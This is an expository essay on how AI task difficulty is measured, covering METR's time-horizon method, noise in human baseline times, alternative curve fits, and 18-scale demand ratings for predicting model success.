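Two competent people can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. Alexander Barry measured this variation in a METR research note of March 2026, using tasks that several baseliners had completed. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which Barry approximated by the geometric mean of everyone's times. For a task whose true length is an hour, about four out of five people would take between 20 minutes and three hours.

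Averaging several attempts reduces the error. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). If two of them succeed, and their times vary as much as Barry found, the geometric mean of their times will be within a factor of about two of the true length 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a ten-minute task from a three-hour one, but often not to determine whether a task rated at three hours is longer than one rated at two.

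Experts' estimates are less accurate. Barry compared METR's estimates for some tasks with later successful attempts at the same tasks, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. In an online discussion, Barry recalled hearing a somewhat worse figure for some of the tasks, with 60% of estimates within a factor of three. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for about 66 (29%) of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite.

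ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around AI systems' time horizons by only 14%. The intervals were already very wide because the suite has so few tasks. But that calculation assumes that the errors on different tasks are independent, so many of them cancel out. If METR had happened to recruit people who were all faster or all slower than usual, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

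### The longest tasks

The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, which matter most for today's AI systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the January 2026 suite, reports that 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured times for only five of them. The earlier suite had 14 tasks of that length, six of them with measured times, so the entire increase came from tasks with estimated times.

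One obstacle is the amount of skilled labor required. Four attempts at a two-day task take eight working days, and if half of them fail, METR gets two usable times. Barry explains that a task gets an estimated time when METR didn't ask anyone to attempt it, when nobody chose to, or when nobody who tried could finish.

Random errors in estimated times also mean that many of the tasks rated longest are actually shorter. Suppose a suite contains 100 tasks that really take four hours and ten that take 16, all with estimated times. If 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four, and the rest are as often too high as too low, about ten of the four-hour tasks and five of the 16-hour tasks will be rated at 16 hours or more. Two-thirds of the tasks with those ratings then really take four hours, even though the estimates are not generally too high.

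Barry concludes that METR's time estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high, which would make the best AI systems look better than they are. When Barry counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight, recent systems' time horizons fell by 10–15%. A statistical correction for noise suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading systems, but Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

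Barry could check estimates only for tasks that somebody later completed. The estimates for tasks that nobody finished are untested, and there is little reason to think they are as accurate. An expert who has watched many people fix bugs in an afternoon knows roughly how long a similar bug will take, but few experts have seen several people independently carry out the same two-week project.

METR has nevertheless had to rely more on estimates, because AI systems now complete most of the tasks that it can afford to time. In November 2026 it published results on a harder suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and its human times are mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). When METR says that a system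 can do a task that takes a person a week, that time is therefore more likely to be estimated than measured.

METR also corrected the human times of 26 tasks between the first suite and the second, including 13 without changing the task's definition. These corrections presumably made the times more accurate, but anyone comparing results from different years has to know which version of the times each result used.

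### Contest times, model estimates and wages

Hacking contests are a ready source of human task times. In a "capture the flag" contest, teams race to break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and the organisers record when each team succeeds. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from such contests, uses the first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. These times come from successful attempts by people who badly wanted to win, so they avoid both the guesswork of estimates and the weak incentives of paid baseliners.

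But a first solve time measures the fastest team instead of a typical person, and it depends on how many teams took part. Suppose a task takes a typical competitor 60 minutes, and competitors' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners. The fastest of ten would usually finish in about 19 minutes and the fastest of 100 in about nine, so the task would look twice as hard in the smaller contest. The times also depend on strategy. A team of five may work on one problem together or on five at once, and if every team leaves a problem until the second day, the first solve time for that problem will include a day when nobody was working on it. So an hour in Cybench and an hour in METR's suite are different quantities, and no fixed conversion rate between them could be right for contests of every size.

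Some testers have asked AI systems for the estimates. *WeirdML time horizons*, a forum analysis of a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, had language models estimate how long each problem would take a median AI researcher. This takes little effort, and specifying a median AI researcher at least makes clear whose time is being estimated. The analysis found that time horizons doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's original figure of seven months. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the growth rate would be the same if every estimate were three times too long.

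*BRIDGE* (2026) replaces estimates with predictions based on AI systems' results. It uses item response theory to estimate how hard each task is for AI models, uses tasks with known human times to work out how this difficulty relates to time, and predicts human times for new tasks. The predictions agreed well with existing human times for SWE-bench and Cybench. They may help fill gaps in a large benchmark, but they can't serve as independent evidence of how hard a task is, because they could change with a new group of AI models.

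Labour cost is the number of hours a task takes multiplied by the worker's wage. If a translation takes ten hours at $40 an hour and a repair to a chip design takes two hours at $200, both cost $400. The wage partly accounts for training, which human time leaves out, since people who have studied for years usually earn more. But it also depends on things unrelated to the task, such as the worker's country and how many others have the same skill. Inflation also raises the cost without changing the work. The prices in SWE-Lancer had little to do with how hard the jobs were, but they are a poor test of labour cost as a measure of difficulty, because a client's fee need not reflect the hours a job takes.

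### When people may use AI tools

How long a task takes a skilled person depends on their tools, so a measured time should be reported with the tools used. Programmers' tools now change quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models to work with, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

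These were hours of active work, another choice that affects the number. A person who writes a request in five minutes, goes to lunch while the model works, and spends ten minutes checking the result has done 15 minutes of active work, though more than an hour has passed.

AI tools don't always save time. In an earlier METR trial, software developers worked on 246 issues, some with AI and some without. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and found that the developers were 19% or 24% slower with AI, depending on the type of average used. The figure was 34% without a correction for a chance imbalance between the two groups. The pilot compared two AI models and had no group working without AI, so its results are compatible with the trial's. But together the two experiments rule out any standard discount for converting times with AI into times without it.

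Lijo also argues that a saving of time means little without a count of the mistakes that got through. In one of Lijo's experiments, AI reviewers checked nine figures in each AI-written brief. When Lijo told them that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, they checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong one got through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. People who trust a tool too much could plausibly save time in the same way. METR's automatic scorers guard against this to some extent, because an attempt with a serious mistake should fail, but they can catch only the mistakes they were written to test for.

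The more basic problem is that human time depends on AI if people may use AI to do the task. A programmer with a good AI agent might spend one minute describing the 56-minute task of converting data between two formats, and two minutes checking the result. Recording three minutes as the human time would make the task count as easier because AI had improved. Failure rates have the same flaw as a measure of difficulty. An AI system's time horizon could even shrink as AI got better, since every task that AI could do would become a task of a few minutes.

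According to *WeirdML time horizons*, even METR's baseliners were allowed to use language models on RE-Bench. Those tasks have a fixed human time of eight hours, so the help couldn't shorten them. But it could raise the scores people reached in that time, which would raise the standard an AI agent has to meet. A new group of baseliners using the models of late 2026 would probably set a much higher standard. An agent that passes today might then fail, even though the agent, the task and the human time were unchanged.

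Times with AI help are still worth collecting for other purposes, such as estimating how much faster research is going. But when a human time is used to measure difficulty, it should be recorded with the tools people could use and the year. Another tester could try to reproduce a result like "three hours for a contractor new to the code, with web search but without AI, in 2026". The year matters even when the rules forbid AI, because programming libraries improve and somebody may publish the solution. The forum post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that some of METR's tasks also rely on websites that have changed since the baseliners used them. An AI agent that attempts such a task today may face an easier or harder problem than the baseliners did.

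## How well human time predicts what AI systems can do

Software tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI systems too. This doesn't have to be true, because testers measure human time only on people. For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the AI systems they tested, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in that average. METR uses this relationship to express an AI system's ability in minutes and hours.

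### From success rates to a time horizon

An AI agent attempts each of METR's tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the Rasch model's shape, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task with human time $t$. METR estimates $h$ and $s$ separately for each AI system. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope, $s$, is how much the log odds of success fall each time $t$ doubles.

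The same equation gives the horizon for any other success rate. Take a system with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, which has a natural logarithm of 1.39. Each halving of the human time adds 0.6 to the log odds, so reaching 80% takes $1.39/0.6 \approx 2.3$ halvings. That makes the task about a fifth as long, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. By the same reasoning, the system succeeds 20% of the time on tasks of about ten hours. If the slope were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be two hours.

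An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself typically works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. METR, which first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

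Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same outcome. If a task's length alone determined an AI system's chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%. Tasks of equal length therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a given system, and the horizon is an average over the tasks that METR happened to include.

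### Growth since 2019

METR published its first results in March 2025. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. Over those six years, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate.

In January 2026, METR measured 14 systems again on a revised suite. These are some of their 50% horizons in minutes:

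| System | First suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Most of the new horizon estimates were within the old margins of error. But the estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

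By May 2026, the best systems were near the limit of what the revised suite could measure, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues therefore used harder tasks for METR's November 2026 results. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, wrote that some of the systems' abilities were still improving exponentially (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

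The systems did better on coding than on tasks that need judgment, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less time than many of the software tasks that AI systems complete, so human time alone would have predicted success. One likely reason for the gap is that AI companies train their systems largely by reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer.

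### Other curves through the same results

METR could have fitted a different curve to the same results, and Barry's research note for METR tested how much this choice matters. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. If a system succeeds on only 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitted curve has to become much flatter. A flatter curve gives a lower 80% horizon and a higher 50% horizon, because the suite has too few very long tasks to constrain the curve at that end.

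Barry showed how odd the effect can be by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were now better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

Barry then tried several other approaches. One assumed that even the best system fails one trivial task in 200, another gave every AI system the same slope, and others let the curve take almost any shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. The choice of method mattered less for most other systems, because their horizons were further from the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

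To test which curve predicts best, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the omitted results. The logistic curve with one slope for all systems had the smallest errors. If all systems share a slope, every system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so reporting both gives no extra information. The data therefore offer little support for saying that one system is unusually reliable for its horizon.

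### A constant rate of failure

None of these curves explains why success should fall with length. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Perhaps an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate would then decay as a radioactive substance does:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

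A system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. The table compares these success rates with those in the earlier logistic example.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 93% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 23% |
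| 16 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

Ord's account predicts that every system's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about a third as long. METR's 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as its 50% horizons. This is only weak evidence against a constant rate of failure, because the logistic curve tends to make 80% horizons too short.

A better test uses a formula that includes Ord's as a special case:

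$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

This is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model when machines break down. The risk of failure per minute is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. When Barry fitted this curve to Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected for errors in the human times, the 50% horizon was 6 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 1 hour 14 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. That ratio corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.66, which is well below 1, though the correction is very uncertain. The Weibull curve also predicted unseen results about as well as most of the logistic curves, so the data can't show which formula is right.

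A falling failure rate could come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't make fewer mistakes as they go along. Suppose that at every task length, an agent's half-life is eight hours on the easier half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the harder half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its overall 50% horizon is then about an hour and a half. It would succeed on 25% of eight-hour tasks, about ten times as often as a single constant rate predicts, because nearly all of its successes would come from the easier half.

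GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon show that such differences between tasks are large. So Ord's explanation is wrong if it means one failure rate applies to all tasks, but it could still be true of each task separately. To test that, researchers would need longer and shorter versions of the same task, or records of when each attempt went wrong.

### When ten times longer is only slightly harder

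METR's logistic curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their analysis of METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the AI system's ability, $\beta$ is a slope shared by all systems, and $f$ converts human time into AI difficulty, a task's place on a scale estimated from which AI systems succeed at it. METR's method makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian made it a spline, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces, and required only that it never go down. In a second version, each task also had its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and tasks from the same family could be harder or easier together.

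The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI systems, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is therefore only slightly harder on average than a three-minute one, while a five-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. One possible reason is that people new to a project spend much of a short task getting familiar with it, which may add little difficulty for an AI system.

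Equal ratios of human time then stand for unequal gains in ability. Suppose AI difficulty rises by 0.3 logits from three minutes to 30 and by 2 logits from 30 minutes to five hours. A system with a three-minute horizon already succeeds on 43% of 30-minute tasks, so a gain of 0.3 logits makes its horizon ten times longer. A system with a 30-minute horizon succeeds on only 12% of five-hour tasks, so the next tenfold increase takes nearly seven times as much improvement, although METR's plot would show both increases as the same size.

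To check that the flat stretch wasn't an accident of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest systems, the spline and the straight line nearly coincided, so the flat stretch is little help in judging whether today's horizons are right.

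Surprisingly, Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores reproduce METR's plot almost exactly. After they stretched and shifted the scores to match the logarithms of METR's time horizons, the $R^2$ between the two was 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons matched METR's less well.

A system's ability score depends on its results on all the tasks, which take from seconds to many hours. The flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, is a small part of that range, so assuming a straight line barely changes the ability scores. The assumption matters only when converting an ability score into a length of time. The straight line spreads the 2–30 minute range evenly over the scale, whereas the spline squeezes it into a narrow band of abilities. METR's plot is therefore a good record of how ability on its tasks has grown, but its labels in minutes can be misleading in that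 range.

There may be other flat or steep stretches above 30 hours, where METR's revised suite has no tasks. Horizons would rise quickly in a flat stretch even if AI systems improved little, and would stall in a steep one even as the systems kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a straight-line model can't detect either kind of stretch.

Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that benchmark scores can show which of two systems is better but not how much better. A small increase in score may reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. The flat stretch is a clear example. The spline corrects it only in the sense that equal steps in ability mean equal changes in the log odds of success, and those changes needn't be equally important. Lewis notes that for scientific breakthroughs, going from no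 successes to a few would matter far more than any later improvement in the success rate.

### Working backwards from AI results

*BRIDGE* predicts human times from AI results, and uses the same method to estimate time horizons on benchmarks where nobody has timed people. It converts difficulty, as estimated from AI results, to human time using a straight line fitted to the logarithm of human time on METR's 170 original tasks. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26, and the fit has an $R^2$ of 0.81.

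With this conversion, *BRIDGE* finds that the horizon of the best systems doubles about every six months. The paper overstates its case when it presents the similarity to METR's seven months as independent validation, because the conversion comes from METR's own human times. At a six-month doubling, the best systems gain one unit of ability about every seven months. If METR's times had implied a factor of 4 per unit instead of 2.26, the same AI results would have given a doubling time of three and a half months. Any error in METR's times that grows with task length would therefore affect both estimates.

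The AI results in *BRIDGE* aren't fully independent of METR's either. The paper includes results from SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and two other benchmarks, but its only results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first version of GPT-4 come from METR. The early part of its trend is therefore a reanalysis of METR's data.

Comparing the predictions with human times from other sources is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, where experts had sorted the repairs into four bands by how long they would take, the typical predicted time rose from each band to the next. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the fastest team's time. Two language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions got the order roughly right but guessed too high. However, the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in Cybench times, and *BRIDGE* left out the tasks that no AI system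 had solved, since their difficulty can't be estimated. The results are good evidence that other software and security tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems, but they add little to the evidence for METR's doubling time.

### Outside software

In July 2025, METR compared different fields and found that time horizons were growing exponentially in other fields too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. An AI system could therefore have a horizon of a day in one kind of work and a few minutes in another, so a single figure for its time horizon makes sense only if the kind of task is clear.

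According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and doubted whether a time horizon was a sound measure for them at all. A plausible explanation is that people spend most of that time watching. An hour-long film takes an hour to watch whether the question is about the colour of a car or why a character lied.

The relationship may also be weak for most ordinary work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time predicted AI success poorly across this broad range of tasks. The "crashing waves" in the title fit a curve where success falls steeply with task length, so progress reaches one length of task after another, while the "rising tides" fit a nearly flat curve, where success rates rise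 at all lengths together.

A time horizon isn't much use when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat. Suppose a system with a two-hour horizon improves by half a logit, so that its success rate on two-hour tasks rises from 50% to 62%. Its horizon becomes 1.8 times as long if the slope is 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, but 32 times as long if the slope is 0.1. Reporting the 32-fold increase would be correct but would make the improvement seem much larger than it was.

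Combining many occupations could flatten the curve even if human time predicted success well within each one. If an AI system can do long tasks in one occupation but only short ones in another, the combined results will include successes on long tasks and failures on shorter ones. Workers' judgments may also differ from the automatic checks that METR uses. Nguyen and Fithian add that when human time predicts poorly, tasks may still fit on a single scale of difficulty, and something other than human time may predict difficulty better, which they suggest could be the case for robotics.

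### Tidy tasks and real work

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026, challenges people who take METR's plot as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. One of its objections is that the tasks are unrealistic because they come with full instructions and a program that checks the result, while many jobs have neither.

Kwa and colleagues had already tested a version of this objection. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that using tidy tasks overstates how long time horizons are but not how fast they grow. The main weakness of this reply is that even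 the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically.

More recent evidence confirms that automatic scores are too generous. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tried six AI models on its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

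The largest reported gap comes from data on how staff at AI companies use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with such data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggested. If that is right, messiness affects how fast horizons grow as well as how long they are.

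But the horizons in this comparison are extrapolated from an index that combines many benchmarks, not measured by METR. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, a problem that Naam's critics raised. In the earlier example, it would fall from 24 minutes to about five if 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, and if more than 20% were, the system wouldn't have an 80% horizon. Staff probably give AI some impossible requests, but even if 15% were impossible, that would explain only a fivefold gap. Much of the rest could well be due to the messiness of real work.

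If researchers knew exactly what made real work harder for AI, they could correct for it. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether simple, measurable properties like these explain why some of METR's tasks are easier for AI than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The post mostly attributes this to the limits of its method and the small dataset, so the idea is still largely untested.

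### A few influential tasks

A horizon can depend on very few tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long, but that there seem to have been only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests. AI companies were cautious about cybersecurity skills at the time because hackers could misuse them, so the failures may reflect what Anthropic had chosen not to train more than how long the tasks were. The post adds that a company could lengthen its system's horizon by training it on such contests, since descriptions of the tasks are public.

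METR's larger suite reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When Barry left out the tasks whose text is public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because this removed five machine-learning research problems on which the model had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those five problems. The drop seems to show only how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

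Kwa and colleagues reply that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every system's horizon will be too long, but the growth rate will hardly change. This is convincing for sampling accidents that affect all systems alike, but it doesn't answer the point about training. If companies begin to train on cybersecurity contests in 2026, only systems from then on will benefit, and the trend will look steeper than it would on other tasks.

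### People fail at long tasks too

METR's plot does not show the length of task at which AI systems fall behind people, though it is easy to read that way. METR's human baseliners nearly always completed tasks of under a minute but failed in about half of their attempts at longer ones. An AI system with the same success rates would have a time horizon of some hours, even though it was as good as the baseliners at every length.

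How much this matters depends on whether the baseliners were stuck or gave up. AI agents also give up. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that in half of them the agent abandoned the task too early. GPT-4's most common problem was repeating an action that didn't work, which accounted for 12 of its 31 failures but only two of o1's 32. It would be unfair to excuse people who gave up while counting the same behaviour against AI systems. Testers could make the comparison fairer by paying people enough for success that few of them quit, and then plotting human and AI success rates side by side at each task length.

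## Rating what a task demands before anyone attempts it

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. One way to find out why is to read each task, before anyone attempts it, and rate how much knowledge, reasoning or attention it requires.

### Eighteen scales

A demand rating is a score for how much of a particular ability a task requires, judged from the task's content. Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, each running from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven are for general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are for knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A separate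 number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

Each level has a written description and three examples. On the attention scale, finding the only blue car in a car park full of red ones is level 1. Finding everyone wearing glasses in a casual photograph of 15 people is level 3, and finding ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport is level 4.

Zhou and colleagues want a level to mean the same on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They derived this rule for the knowledge scales from education statistics, then extended it to the other scales. The rule can't be right for attention, since far more than one person in 100 can find the glasses in that photograph, so level 3 for attention and level 3 for chemistry are probably not equally hard.

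One of their examples shows how the scales separate sources of difficulty that a failure rate would combine. The question is who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing, with four names to choose from. It gets a 2 for attention, and its unguessability is 75%. By the written descriptions, it should get a 1 for verbal expression, because picking an option takes almost no writing. A longer version has a redundant opening sentence and eight names. Attention rises to 3 and unguessability to 87.5%, but the solver needs to know the same fact about boxing. A higher failure rate on the longer version would show that it was harder but wouldn't explain why.

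### Ratings by a language model

Rating thousands of items by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues gave the job to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. For each scale, GPT-4o received the written levels and the item, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which makes 289,944 ratings. These are some of its ratings for two of the items, a question about population and what appears to be a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

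| Scale | Population question | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 0 | 5 |
| Natural sciences | 0 | 4 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 2 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 0 |

To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 counts as good. They settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for applied sciences. Outsiders who had only the written descriptions might agree less than people who worked on the project.

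### Ability profiles

The ratings also provide a way to measure AI models. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on all the items and estimated each model's ability on each scale as follows:

1. For each level of the scale, take the items rated at that level, leaving out any with a higher rating on another scale. The medical question, for example, counts towards applied sciences but not towards logical reasoning.
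2. Plot the model's success rate against the level.
3. Fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

For knowledge of the natural sciences, this gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, an ability of 4.3. The model correctly answered 62% of the items used for this estimate. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest items would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other AI models performed, unlike ability estimates in item response theory (IRT).

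The 18 abilities form the model's profile. Larger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics. They also did better at questions about other people's minds, though there were only about 300 of those. Ability scores above 5 are less certain because the collection has few items that hard and the fitted curve relies on an assumption that every model would fail completely at level 20.

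Profiles can also explain why a model's scores differ across tests of the same ability. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, notes that one model can score above 90% on an easier reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one. The first score alone would suggest that the model can reason, and the second that it can't.

### Predicting success on new items

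Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives a rough prediction of success. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead used a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each AI model, using each item's 18 ratings, its unguessability, and whether the model succeeded on it.

They measured the predictions by their AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. They compared the ratings with two methods that use the item's text directly. One represents the words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the other retrains a small language model to predict success. These are the averages for the 15 models:

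| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predict no better than the retrained model on familiar tasks, but they lose less accuracy on unfamiliar ones, where people most need predictions. The loss was still large for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, with the predictions' AUC falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses partly to a shortage of very hard items. If they are right, the current set of items would probably work even worse for the much stronger models of late 2026.

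Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on new tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items in the 2025 collection correctly, so always predicting that it would succeed would be 71% accurate on that collection.

### What several numbers cost

Profiles avoid the crossing problem, where the harder of two tasks depends on the solver, because they allow each solver its own ranking. The medical question can be easier than a logic puzzle for a model with a lot of medical knowledge and weak logic, and harder for another model. The same ratings can predict both results.

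With 18 separate scales, most pairs of items no longer have a definite order of difficulty. One item is certain to be at least as hard as another for every solver only if none of its ratings is lower. The medical question is rated at least as high as the population question on 17 of the 18 scales, but the pair still has no definite order because the medical question demands no everyday knowledge and the population question demands a little. If ratings on different scales were unrelated and never tied, only about one pair of items in 131,000 would have a definite order. Real ratings tend to rise together, so the true share is higher.

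Combining the scales into a single ranking requires deciding how much each one counts, and the right weights differ between solvers. Fewer scales would make the system simpler, and Zhou and colleagues found that six predicted success about as well as all 18.

Profiles also can't account for differences that no scale covers. A logic puzzle with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No" can have identical demands, so the ratings would predict the same result for both, even for the two models that each gave the same answer every time.

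### Whether the ratings are independent of AI

A demand rating doesn't change when AI systems improve, if the rater stays the same. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses the same 18 scales, calls this approach criterion-referenced, meaning that an item's level comes from a written standard instead of a group of solvers' results. In this sense, the ratings are more independent of AI than failure rates or IRT difficulties.

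But the rater is itself an AI system, and its limitations can affect the ratings. GPT-4o failed about 29% of the items, so it rated some 4,600 questions it couldn't answer, apparently without seeing the correct answers. A rater that can't solve a problem may miss the step that makes it hard, or rate it too hard because it overlooked a short solution.

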